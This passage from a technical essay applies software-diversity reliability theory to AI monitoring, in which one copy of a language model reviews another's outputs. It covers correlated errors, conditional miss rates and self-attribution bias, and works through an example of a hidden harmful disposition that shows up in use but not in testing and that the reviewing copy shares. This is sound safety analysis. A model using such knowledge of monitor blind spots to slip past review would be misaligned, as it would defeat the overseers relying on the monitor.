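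The published counts also show how often a pair fails if it needs only one working version. When k versions fail a test, both versions fail in k(k − 1)/2 of the 351 possible pairs. Over the 1,255 tests, this adds up to 4,550 pair failures, or about 13 per pair.

| Average over all combinations | Failures per million tests | Failures per million if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 700 | 700 |
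| Three versions, majority vote | 37 | 1.1 |
| Two versions, either one sufficient | 13 | 0.36 |

A second version would have prevented about 98% of failures. Multiplying the versions' failure rates would have correctly predicted a large improvement, but would have underestimated the joint failure rate by a factor of 36.

A few versions strongly affect the averages. When Littlewood and colleagues left out the worst program, the advantage of voting fell from 19 times to 11 times.

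### The dispute

Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his former students, argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual imitation of the method. They objected that the programmers were students doing a class project with no prescribed development method, that the program was small, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cited their own experiment with six programming languages, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

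*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) says that the UCLA experiment counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Given what the fault analysis had shown, finding few identical faults is weak evidence of independence. As for quality, the 27 programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. All these experiments, including the critics' own, used students. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote faults that caused failures correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

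Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that if a majority of versions fail in different ways, the voter does not pass on a wrong answer. This matters for a system that can shut down safely when its channels disagree. It made no difference in this experiment, where voting separately on each of the 241 values gave identical results. Each value was either true or false, so two wrong values for the same item always agreed.

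The strongest reply to the critics came from a NASA experiment in which twenty programs, written at four universities by a method close to UCLA's, also failed in ways that were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team that reached this conclusion. Knight and Leveson were right about independence, and their claim was narrower than many of the attacks on it suggested. They had advised against relying on N-version programming in critical systems where the reliability analysis assumed independence, but they had not said the method was useless.

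The critics were right that the development process mattered. Bishop describes a later experiment by N-version supporters with more careful specification and much more testing. No fault appeared in more than two of the 12 versions, and 11 versions had no known fault after the final acceptance test. But the average three-version system, built from the programs as they stood after the first acceptance test, was only about 13 times as reliable as a single version, or 58 times if the voting system's ability to correct errors is included. Better development reduced the number of shared faults but did not make failures independent. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still call fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

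Testing may also be better at removing faults that only one version has than faults the versions share. Bishop summarises a German experiment with three reactor shutdown programs in which specification problems accounted for 12 of 104 faults overall but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared mistakes survive because the people who write the tests are likely to overlook the same cases as the programmers.

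### Why the gain varies so much

Experiments to commercial standards have been limited to very few versions. In 1985, Anderson and colleagues built a system in which one version runs, a check examines its result, and a second version takes over if the check fails. This is closer to a writer and a reviewer than a majority vote is. Littlewood and colleagues report that the system masked about 70% of the failures that the first version would have had alone. In the remaining 30%, either the check accepted a bad result or the second version also failed. The reduction is worth having, but far fewer failures would have got through if they had been independent and individually rare.

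With the NASA programs, the gain varied widely with the conditions of use. The researchers simulated sensor failures, which created six operating states. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a three-version system was about twice as reliable as a single version in one state and 64 times as reliable in another.

Two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether diversity helps more as the versions get better. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that it does, and used this to defend building several ordinary versions instead of one excellent one. Littlewood and colleagues tested the idea by discarding the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson set. With nine discarded, the advantage of voting rose to 47 times, which supports Hatton, although it fell as low as 7 times when fewer were discarded. The NASA data showed the opposite trend, with the smallest gain in the state where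 single versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the conflict is enough to rule out extrapolating from weak versions to strong ones.

Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used more than 2.5 million entries to an online programming contest, covering over 1,500 problems. He typically ran each program on 2,500 or 10,000 demands. For reliable programs, adding a second version cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100 on average. Choosing a second version written in a different language (C, C++ or Pascal) improved reliability only a little more. Unreliable programs failed almost independently.

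With this many programs, researchers could measure the difficulty function directly. It was fairly flat for one fairly simple problem with over six thousand programs. Some groups of programs behaved identically, usually because they contained the same mistake, but across the whole population no small set of demands was much harder than the rest. The gain from a second version was therefore close to what independent failures would give, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts when difficulty hardly varies.

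This is good evidence that near-independence can occur, but it gives little reassurance about highly reliable systems. If two versions each fail on one demand in five, multiplying their failure rates understates the joint failure rate by a factor of five at most. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, the factor can be as high as 10,000. Contest programmers also debug in an unusual way, often knowing only that an answer was wrong.

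### Three pairs from the same experiment

All the controlled experiments known to Littlewood and colleagues found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single-version systems. An assessor can therefore reasonably expect some benefit from a second version, but the benefit varies enormously from pair to pair. Knight and Leveson published the number of joint failures for every pairing of a Virginia version with a California one, and three of these pairs show the range.

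| Pair | Failures of the first | Failures of the second | Joint failures | Joint failures if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 8 and 20 | 323 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| Versions 6 and 20 | 1,149 | 936 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Versions 1 and 17 | 2 | 269 | 2 | 0.0005 |

Students at different universities wrote versions 8 and 20, but version 20 failed every test that version 8 failed, so adding it to version 8 would have achieved nothing. Version 6 was more than three times as likely to fail as version 8, but it would have been about a hundred times better as a partner for version 20. An assessor who had only the separate failure rates would have chosen version 8 as the partner.

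Adding a third version would not necessarily have helped. Versions 3 and 20 failed together on 325 tests, so a majority vote among versions 3, 8 and 20 would have failed at least 325 times, slightly more often than version 8 alone.

Running both versions on the same tests would have exposed the first pair quickly. The third pair is much harder to judge. Version 17 failed both of the tests that version 1 failed, but two failures in a million tests are easy to miss. In a trial of 46,000 tests, the number needed to support a pfd of 1 in 10,000, version 1 has a better than 90% chance of not failing at all, in which case the assessor would learn nothing about how often version 17 fails with it.

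## Applying the calculation to two copies of one model

Eckhardt and Lee developed their formulas for teams of programmers, and Littlewood and Miller developed theirs for teams using different methods. The formulas apply to two copies of a trained model only if each part of them has a counterpart in the models.

In the original probability models, each version is a separate draw. In same-model monitoring, both copies are the same trained version, so they come from a single draw. They can differ only in the text they receive and the random choices they make while generating output.

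### Two runs at the same task

Suppose both copies receive the same prompt and always choose the most likely next word. They then produce the same output, so the pair fails exactly as often as one copy.

Small differences in input can keep identical copies from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues describe "data diversity", in which copies of a program receive slightly different inputs. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software loosely in step and survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because many of them needed a particular internal state that rarely arose on both machines at once. Ammann and Knight reran launch interceptor programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment on slightly altered inputs after a failure. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The nearest equivalent for a language model is rewording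 the prompt, which should help when the failure depends on the wording, but hardly at all when the model has the underlying fact wrong.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Eckhardt and Lee's versions either always fail on a demand or never do, but Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that the theory can drop this assumption by giving each version a probability of failing on each demand. For two runs of one model, θ(x) becomes the proportion of its runs that fail on demand x, and the formula keeps its shape:

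P(both runs fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

Independence on any given demand was an idealisation for human teams, but it holds by construction for two runs that receive the same prompt and make separate random choices. How much a second run helps therefore depends only on how the model's failures are spread over the demands. Each model in this table fails on 1% of demands on average.

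| How the failures are spread | How often two runs both fail |
|---|---|
| Every run fails on 1% of demands | 1 in 100 |
| Half of runs fail on 2% of demands | 1 in 200 |
| One run in ten fails on 10% of demands | 1 in 1,000 |
| One run in a hundred fails on every demand | 1 in 10,000 |

If the system stops whenever two answers disagree, these figures are upper limits on how often a wrong answer gets through. A developer can also measure the difficulties behind them by running the model hundreds of times on the same prompt. This measurement is rarely possible with human teams. A developer who only needs to estimate E[θ(X)²] can run the model twice per demand and count how often both runs fail, as long as someone can recognise a failure.

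### Writing and reviewing as two methods

A reviewer does not repeat the writer's task, so Littlewood and Miller's version of the formula fits better, with writing as method A and reviewing as method B. Let θA(x) be the probability that the writer produces a harmful output on demand x, and θB(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. Then

P(harm gets through) = E[θA(X)θB(X)] = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)).

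Unlike either channel in the two-channel shutdown system, the reviewer reads what the other component produced. On the same demand, the writer may make a glaring error on one run and a subtle one on another. The formula stays exact if θB(x) is an average over the harmful outputs that the writer produces on x, weighted by how often it produces each. But θB then depends on the writer as well as the reviewer, so giving the writer new instructions can change the reviewer's miss rate even if the reviewer is unchanged.

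The definition also gives θB(x) no natural value where the writer never produces a harmful output, because the reviewer then has nothing to miss. To measure an average miss rate over all demands, someone has to plant errors, and the result depends on which errors they choose.

We can't assume that the covariance is close to zero just because writing and reviewing are very different jobs. Safety engineers know a similar argument from functional diversity, in which two channels do different jobs using different inputs. For example, one channel might shut down a reactor based on temperature and the other based on pressure. In *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999) assume, in the argument's favour, that the two channels' programs fail independently for every combination of temperature and pressure. The probability that both fail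 is then the product of the two programs' difficulties, averaged over all the combinations that occur.

That average would equal the product of the two separate failure rates if temperature and pressure varied independently, but in a real plant the same event drives both. If the events that produce temperatures one program handles badly also tend to produce pressures the other handles badly, the programs will fail together more often than that product, even though they share no inputs. Littlewood and colleagues still recommend functional diversity for making systems reliable, and object only to treating it as proof of independence.

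The writer and reviewer are more closely coupled than the pressure and temperature channels. The reviewer works from the writer's output, perhaps including the writer's explanation of why the change is correct, whereas the pressure channel does not get its readings from the temperature channel. Tangled, badly documented code also makes a change harder to write and to check, whoever the reviewer is. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer, the two also share the model's misconceptions, such as a misunderstanding of how a library handles time zones.

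Littlewood and colleagues write in their 2001 survey that using different sensors and actuators is a good way to avoid shared physical failures, but that this reasoning does not extend to design faults in the processing. They want positive evidence for any claim that failures from design faults are only weakly correlated. In same-model monitoring, the two copies share the same processing.

### What a copy can catch

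A copy can still be useful as a reviewer. A model can make a slip, such as forgetting to close a file, that it would recognise at once if it looked for it. On such demands, θB can be low even where θA is high. The copy's value depends on how many of the writer's harmful outputs are slips rather than the result of something the model consistently gets wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues varied how much reasoning the Codex reviewer could do and found that it still caught a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the writer's reasoning budget. As they reduced the budget, however, performance fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. They also found that a model caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could search the whole code base and run the code. The result of running a program does not depend on what the model has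 learned about a library, so a test with times from two different zones can expose a misconception that both copies share, but only if someone or something thinks of running that test.

A fresh context matters too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes, either in the conversation that had produced the action or in a new one. The models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn. On one set of programming tasks, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ratings given in a new conversation scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. Telling a model that it had written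 the code made little difference. A reviewing agent with its own context avoids this bias, even if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code.

A fresh copy can still miss most errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model review them. A review in a new session found 27% of the errors on average, about the same as a single review in the original session (28%), but with fewer false alarms. The new session's only robust advantage was over a second review in the original session, which found 23% and raised more false alarms than the first. Song's records for these reviews are transcriptions without the raw model output, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

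Repeating the fresh review helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which reuses the same material, reports that two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by another developer's model raised the figure to 56.7%. The other model may have helped because it was different or because it was a better reviewer, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

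However, planted errors are not the model's own, and a model's ability to notice its own mistakes varies with the task. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models reconsidering questions with definite answers changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones. On a subjective rating task the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so a changed answer was little or no sign that the original was wrong. Even on the objective questions, accuracy barely improved, because the models often replaced one wrong answer with another. Failing to find the right answer matters less for a monitor, which only has to stop the bad output.

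A reviewer can also achieve a low miss rate by rejecting too much. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review detected more errors than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Few engineering teams would keep a reviewer that rejected so many sound changes. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat higher miss rate so that engineers would trust the comments. A safety case must therefore use the miss rate measured at the reviewer's actual operating setting and report the false-alarm rate beside it.

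### A disposition that both copies share

So far the only uncertainty has been about demands and random choices. An assessor is also uncertain about the model itself, which may have a hidden disposition to act harmfully. Salako and Strigini extended Littlewood and Miller's model to cover this kind of uncertainty. They call anything that affects the development of both versions a common influence, and they include facts that are already settled but that the assessor does not know. Writing H for the unknown fact, their result is

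P(both fail) = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)) + E[Cov(θA(X, H), θB(X, H) | X)].

The first two terms are Littlewood and Miller's, with difficulties averaged over the possible values of H. The third measures how the two failure probabilities vary together on each demand as H varies, averaged over demands. If training models in a certain way always produces the same blind spot, that blind spot makes some demands difficult and appears in the second term, whereas a disposition that this particular model may or may not have acquired belongs in the third.

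Suppose that half of the models a training process could produce always fail on some demand, and the other half never do. Two models trained separately by that process would both fail on it with probability 1/4, but two copies of one model would both fail with probability 1/2. More generally, Salako and Strigini prove that, for two versions built by the same process, replacing a shared influence with two separate draws from the same distribution never raises the pair's expected failure rate. They add that keeping everything else equal is the hard part. It would be hard here too, since a developer's alternative to a copy is often a weaker model.

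An example with made-up figures, not estimates for a real model, shows how large the third term can be. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of having a hidden harmful disposition. If it does, it acts harmfully on 10% of demands, and its copy misses 90% of those harmful outputs. If it doesn't, it produces a harmful output by mistake on 0.1% of demands, and its copy misses 5% of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, all demands are equally difficult.

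| | Probability | Rate of harmful outputs | Copy's miss rate | Rate at which harm gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition present | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Disposition absent | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Weighted average | | 0.00595 | 0.0925 | 0.00455 |

Multiplying the two average rates gives 0.00595 × 0.0925, or about 0.00055. The true joint probability is 0.00455, about eight times higher. Writer and reviewer fail independently in each row of the table, so the whole difference comes from not knowing which row applies. One harmful output raises the probability of the disposition from 5% to 84%, which also raises the probability that the copy will miss that output.

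In any deployment, harm would get through on either 9% of demands or 1 in 20,000, so none would show the average rate of 0.00455. The 9% case accounts for 99% of the expected harm. A disposition stays with the model, and every pair of copies in service has it at the same time. In Littlewood's pump example, by contrast, a hostile environment disables both pumps on one occasion and may be gone by the next.

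If the test demands triggered the disposition, testers would notice a model that misbehaves on one demand in ten, since thirty test demands would have a 96% chance of producing at least one harmful output. The example is therefore worrying only if the disposition appears in use and not in testing. In that case, the testers would measure 0.001 and 0.05 whether or not the model had the disposition. Multiplying those figures gives 1 in 20,000, but the expected rate is about 91 times higher.

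The figure of 0.05 for the disposition is the hardest to defend, because it is a judgement about one model and nobody has a frequency to base it on. Reducing it to 0.01 lowers the joint probability to 0.00095, which is still about eight times the product of the averages. At 0.001, the joint probability is 0.00014, or two and a half times the product. An assessor would need to be very confident that the disposition was absent before ignoring the third term.

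The joint failure rate also depends heavily on whether the disposition affects reviewing. If it raised the writer's rate of harmful output but left the reviewer's miss rate at 0.05, multiplying the two rates would give the right answer, about 0.0003. The joint rate exceeds the product because the same disposition raises both rates, which can happen without deliberate coordination between the copies.

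### The miss rate to estimate

In the example, the copy's average miss rate is 9%, but its miss rate on the harmful outputs that the model actually produces is 0.00455 / 0.00595, or 76%. This second figure is the conditional miss rate. In terms of the difficulty functions,

conditional miss rate = E[θA(X)θB(X)] / E[θA(X)],

which is the reviewer's miss rate with each demand weighted by how often the writer produces something harmful on it. When there is an unknown disposition, the averages run over that as well. Multiplying the writer's rate of harmful outputs by the conditional miss rate gives the rate at which harm gets through, with no assumption of independence.

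*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses the same weighting for finding faults in ordinary software. It considers a program whose developers remove every fault that a check finds. The program's remaining failure rate is its original rate multiplied by the check's miss rate, with each fault weighted by its share of the failures. A check that finds many faults may therefore improve reliability only slightly if it misses the ones that cause most of the failures.

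They illustrate their model with an experiment on railway signalling, in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested it. Some faults concerned labels that describe permitted train movements. Signalling engineers had made mistakes in writing these labels and in independently checking their colleagues' labels.

| | Missed by code checkers | Missed by testers |
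|---|---|---|
| Faults in train-movement labels | 70% | 29% |
| Other faults | 33% | 55% |

A quarter of the planted faults concerned the labels, so checkers missed 43% of all faults on average and testers missed 48%. Suppose instead that label faults caused three quarters of a program's failures, and that checkers and testers were still as good at finding each kind of fault. Weighted by failures, the miss rate would be 61% for checking and 36% for testing. Checking, which did better on the planted faults, would then do much worse than testing.

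The data also show the limits of repeating a check. Two separate checks by the same method would together miss 18% of the faults if they were independent. The model predicts 24%, because a fault that one checker misses is likely to be hard for the next to find. One check and one test would miss 19%, even though testing was the weaker method on its own.

Planted errors measure an AI reviewer's conditional miss rate only if they resemble the writer's own harmful outputs in kind and frequency. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias towards its own actions was strongest when it judged something it had just generated, and much weaker or absent when it judged material written by people or other models. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere may therefore overestimate how well it monitors its own work in service.

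Collecting the right sample is slow. If the writer produces a harmful output on 1 in 1,000 demands, finding a hundred of them means examining about 100,000 outputs. The harmful outputs also have to be identified by something other than the copy, such as expert readers, tests that run the code, or records of harm discovered later. If the copy selects the sample, the sample will exclude every harmful output it misses, and its measured miss rate will be zero whatever its true miss rate.

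## Measuring how far language models share their errors

A conditional miss rate has to be measured on the writer's own harmful outputs, and few developers will have enough of them. It is easier to measure how often two language models, or two runs of one model, go wrong on the same test or question, and researchers have done this more often. Their results indicate how large the dependence can be and which kinds of variety reduce it, but the figures are hard to compare because each study corrects for different things.

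### Counting joint failures against chance

Suppose two programs run on the same 100 tests. Program 1 fails 10 of them and program 2 fails 20. If their failures are unrelated, each test that defeats program 1 has a 20% chance of also defeating program 2. With F₁ and F₂ for the numbers of failures and T for the number of tests, the expected number of joint failures is

F₁F₂ / T = 10 × 20 / 100 = 2.

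If both programs actually fail on 8 tests, they fail together four times as often as chance predicts.

Small counts can mislead, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) divides the excess by its standard deviation. The variance under independence is F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)), or 1.45 in this example. The standard deviation is therefore 1.2, and the score is (8 − 2) / 1.2, or about 5. Independent failures would seldom give a score above 2. A negative score means the programs tend to fail on different tests.

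The score also depends on the number of tests, T. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1), which is 3 on ten tests and almost 10 on a hundred.

Some joint failures occur on tests that almost any program would fail. Suppose 20 of the 100 tests are edge cases, such as the largest input the specification allows, and both programs fail more often on them.

| | Tests | Program 1 fails | Program 2 fails | Expected joint failures |
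|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 80 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Edge cases | 20 | 8 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Sum of the two groups | 100 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 |
| All tests pooled | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |

Treating the groups separately raises the expected number of joint failures from 2 to 5, so the difficulty of the edge cases explains half of the apparent excess. Eckhardt and Lee's variance term describes this effect. An assessor who wants to know how often the pair fails should use the uncorrected figure of 8, because the harm is the same whatever the cause. The correction matters to a developer choosing a partner for program 1, because joint failures caused by hard tests would probably persist with any partner, while the remaining excess might disappear with a different one.

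Studies of question answering need a correction for accuracy as well. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two accurate models agree often even if their errors have nothing in common. If each is right 90% of the time, independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. The usual remedy is to divide the excess agreement by the largest excess possible:

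(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two models' results match on 88% of questions, the corrected score is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. When the match rate rises from 82% to 88%, the share of questions that both models get wrong quadruples, from 1% to 4%.

Many studies report a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If answers are simply right or wrong and both models have the same error rate p, then

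P(second is wrong, given that the first is wrong) = p + r(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.33, this gives 0.4, which matches the example. When errors are rare, the result is close to r itself, so with a correlation of 0.5, the second model is wrong on about half of the questions the first gets wrong, whatever their exact accuracy. But a correlation measured on hard questions may not hold on easier ones.

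### Tempting wrong answers

When two models both answer a four-option question wrongly, each has picked one of three wrong options. If they chose at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time. If one wrong option is misleading enough to draw 70% of wrong answers and the other two draw 15% each, the models would pick the same one 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the time.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by calculating, for each question, how often the other models in their study give the same wrong answer when they are wrong. They use the result in setting the chance level for the pair they are testing. The correction isolates what is specific to a pair, but it can hide errors that all the models share. If every model has learned the same misconception from the same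 web pages, the misconception becomes part of the chance level and largely drops out of the result, even though a model used to check another would still share it.

Whether a monitor has to make the same error as the model it checks in order to miss that error depends on how it works. A monitor that solves the problem itself and compares the answers misses an error only if it makes the same one, while a monitor that reads the output and looks for faults can also miss errors it would never have made.

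### Programs written by language models

Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The prompts gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning or asked for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at every combination of problem, language and prompt. Three basic tests then screened out 41% of the programs, much as Knight and Leveson's acceptance tests screened their students' work.

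Programs that had faults tended to fail on the same tests. On ordinary tests, the average score for a pair was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. On edge cases, the average was 3.39 and the proportion was about 72%. Part of that rise comes from the larger number of edge cases, since each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases on average.

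Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes among three or five programs to measure how much dependent failures reduce the benefit of voting. They divided the actual gain in reliability by the gain expected if failures were independent. Average reliability, which they define as the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Five programs with independent failures would have reached roughly 0.95.

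| Programs in the group | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

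Using different models made the most difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. This is discouraging for same-model monitoring, because instructions are one of the few things a developer can vary between two copies. But all three prompts asked for a working program, whereas a reviewer is given a different task. The table also covers majority voting, in which a correct program can be outvoted. A reviewer can flag an error without winning a vote, so the figure of 0.27 is not an estimate of how many errors a copy would catch.

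Average reliability is a misleading way to compare single-model groups with mixed ones. Single-model groups had the highest average, 0.94 with five programs, but only because the strongest models passed the initial screening more often and so contributed more of those groups. Mixing models did not beat the best model. The most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 0.98 alone.

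Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems and found that different patterns of failure often had the same root cause. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected. Thirty-four partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring its layout. A count of joint failures on a few dozen tests would make these programs look fairly diverse, but a run of awkward layouts in actual use could cause most of them to fail.

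Ron and colleagues reran the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents that wrote the programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Changing the language made little difference to which tests caused joint failures. Of the 429 tests with joint failures, Shape of Code counts 426 that at least two Pascal programs failed, and 424 each for Python and Rust. At least 416 tests must therefore have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a model from any developer might misread.

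Voting still helped. Groups of three averaged 131 failures per million tests, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of the groups never failed. This threefold improvement was much smaller than the nineteenfold improvement among the students' programs.

### Answers from different models

The largest comparison of answers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and counts only the questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

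When two models both answered a question wrongly, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A developer who buys a monitor from another company therefore cannot assume that it will make different errors.

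Their chance level assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option, so especially plausible wrong options probably account for some of the excess. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a smaller study with the same limitation, found a more extreme result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

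Tieman and Markou allowed for traps and still found excess agreement. They ran 38 models five times on each question from ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. The result averaged about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of this excess comes from questions that are hard for every model, because the chance level is based on each model's overall error rate.

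To predict which models would fail together without testing them on the task, they also collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. If two answers take 1,000 bytes each when compressed separately and 1,600 together, the distance between them is (1,600 − 1,000) / 1,000, or 0.6. A duplicate would score close to 0 and an unrelated text close to 1. They adjusted this distance using scrambled versions of the same answers, to remove the effect of models using different characters.

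Pairs that were further apart on the adjusted measure shared fewer errors. After Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval excluded zero on only four. This correlation explains about 5% of the differences in ranking between pairs, which might help a developer shortlist monitors but is too little to justify choosing one without joint tests. Corrected agreement fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant, so even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Without the scrambling step, more distant pairs appeared to share slightly more errors.

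Correlations vary widely across other tasks. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65, with models often making different types of error. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from a calculator's rounded result, so many of these errors were small. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

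One pair of models may be an exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. These deviations had an average correlation of 0.90 across eight models, but only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model. With 62 tasks, the true correlation for that pair could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36. Even 0.36 would be unusually low, so it would be worth testing whether the pair differs as much on code or monitoring.

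### Repeated answers from one model

Few of these comparisons include a model paired with itself. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) make that comparison for Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They asked 15 models 529 questions, collected 2.5 million answers, and measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

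Each error can be split into the model's average error on that question and the single run's deviation from that average. The deviations were essentially uncorrelated between runs, as expected when runs make separate random choices. But the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors, so errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 across questions, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models.

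For averages, a standard formula converts a correlation ρ into the number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.906 between their errors, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent answers. One answer from each of thirty different models would be equivalent to about 1.65. In the measurements, averaging thirty answers from one model typically cut its error by 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the errors had been independent and centred on the truth.

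Making the model's choices more random changed the error of the average answer by at most about 1%. When copies saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of answers shrank by 93%, but the average error on each question hardly changed. Agreement between copies that have discussed a question is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

The models were small by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning. They note that the cause of the correlation is unclear, since shared training text, awkwardly constructed questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce it. When they removed the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers, the models' average errors changed little, so mistakes in the key are not the main explanation.

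### Whether newer models differ

Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Even after correcting for accuracy and counting different wrong answers as disagreement, they found that similarity rose with accuracy.

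For programs, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend between different models. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the weaker models shared elementary mistakes. On one problem, 254 programs failed because they ran too slowly, and four models had written 209 of them. Repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed together. On edge cases, the difference between pairing a model with itself and pairing it with another was largest for strong models such as GPT-OSS.

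These results may be compatible. As a model becomes more accurate on multiple-choice questions, its remaining errors are more likely to involve highly misleading items or faulty answer keys, both of which push models towards the same wrong option. A contest program can be wrong in many more ways. The second result matters more for same-model monitoring, because greater capability may make models more different from each other without doing the same for two runs of one model.

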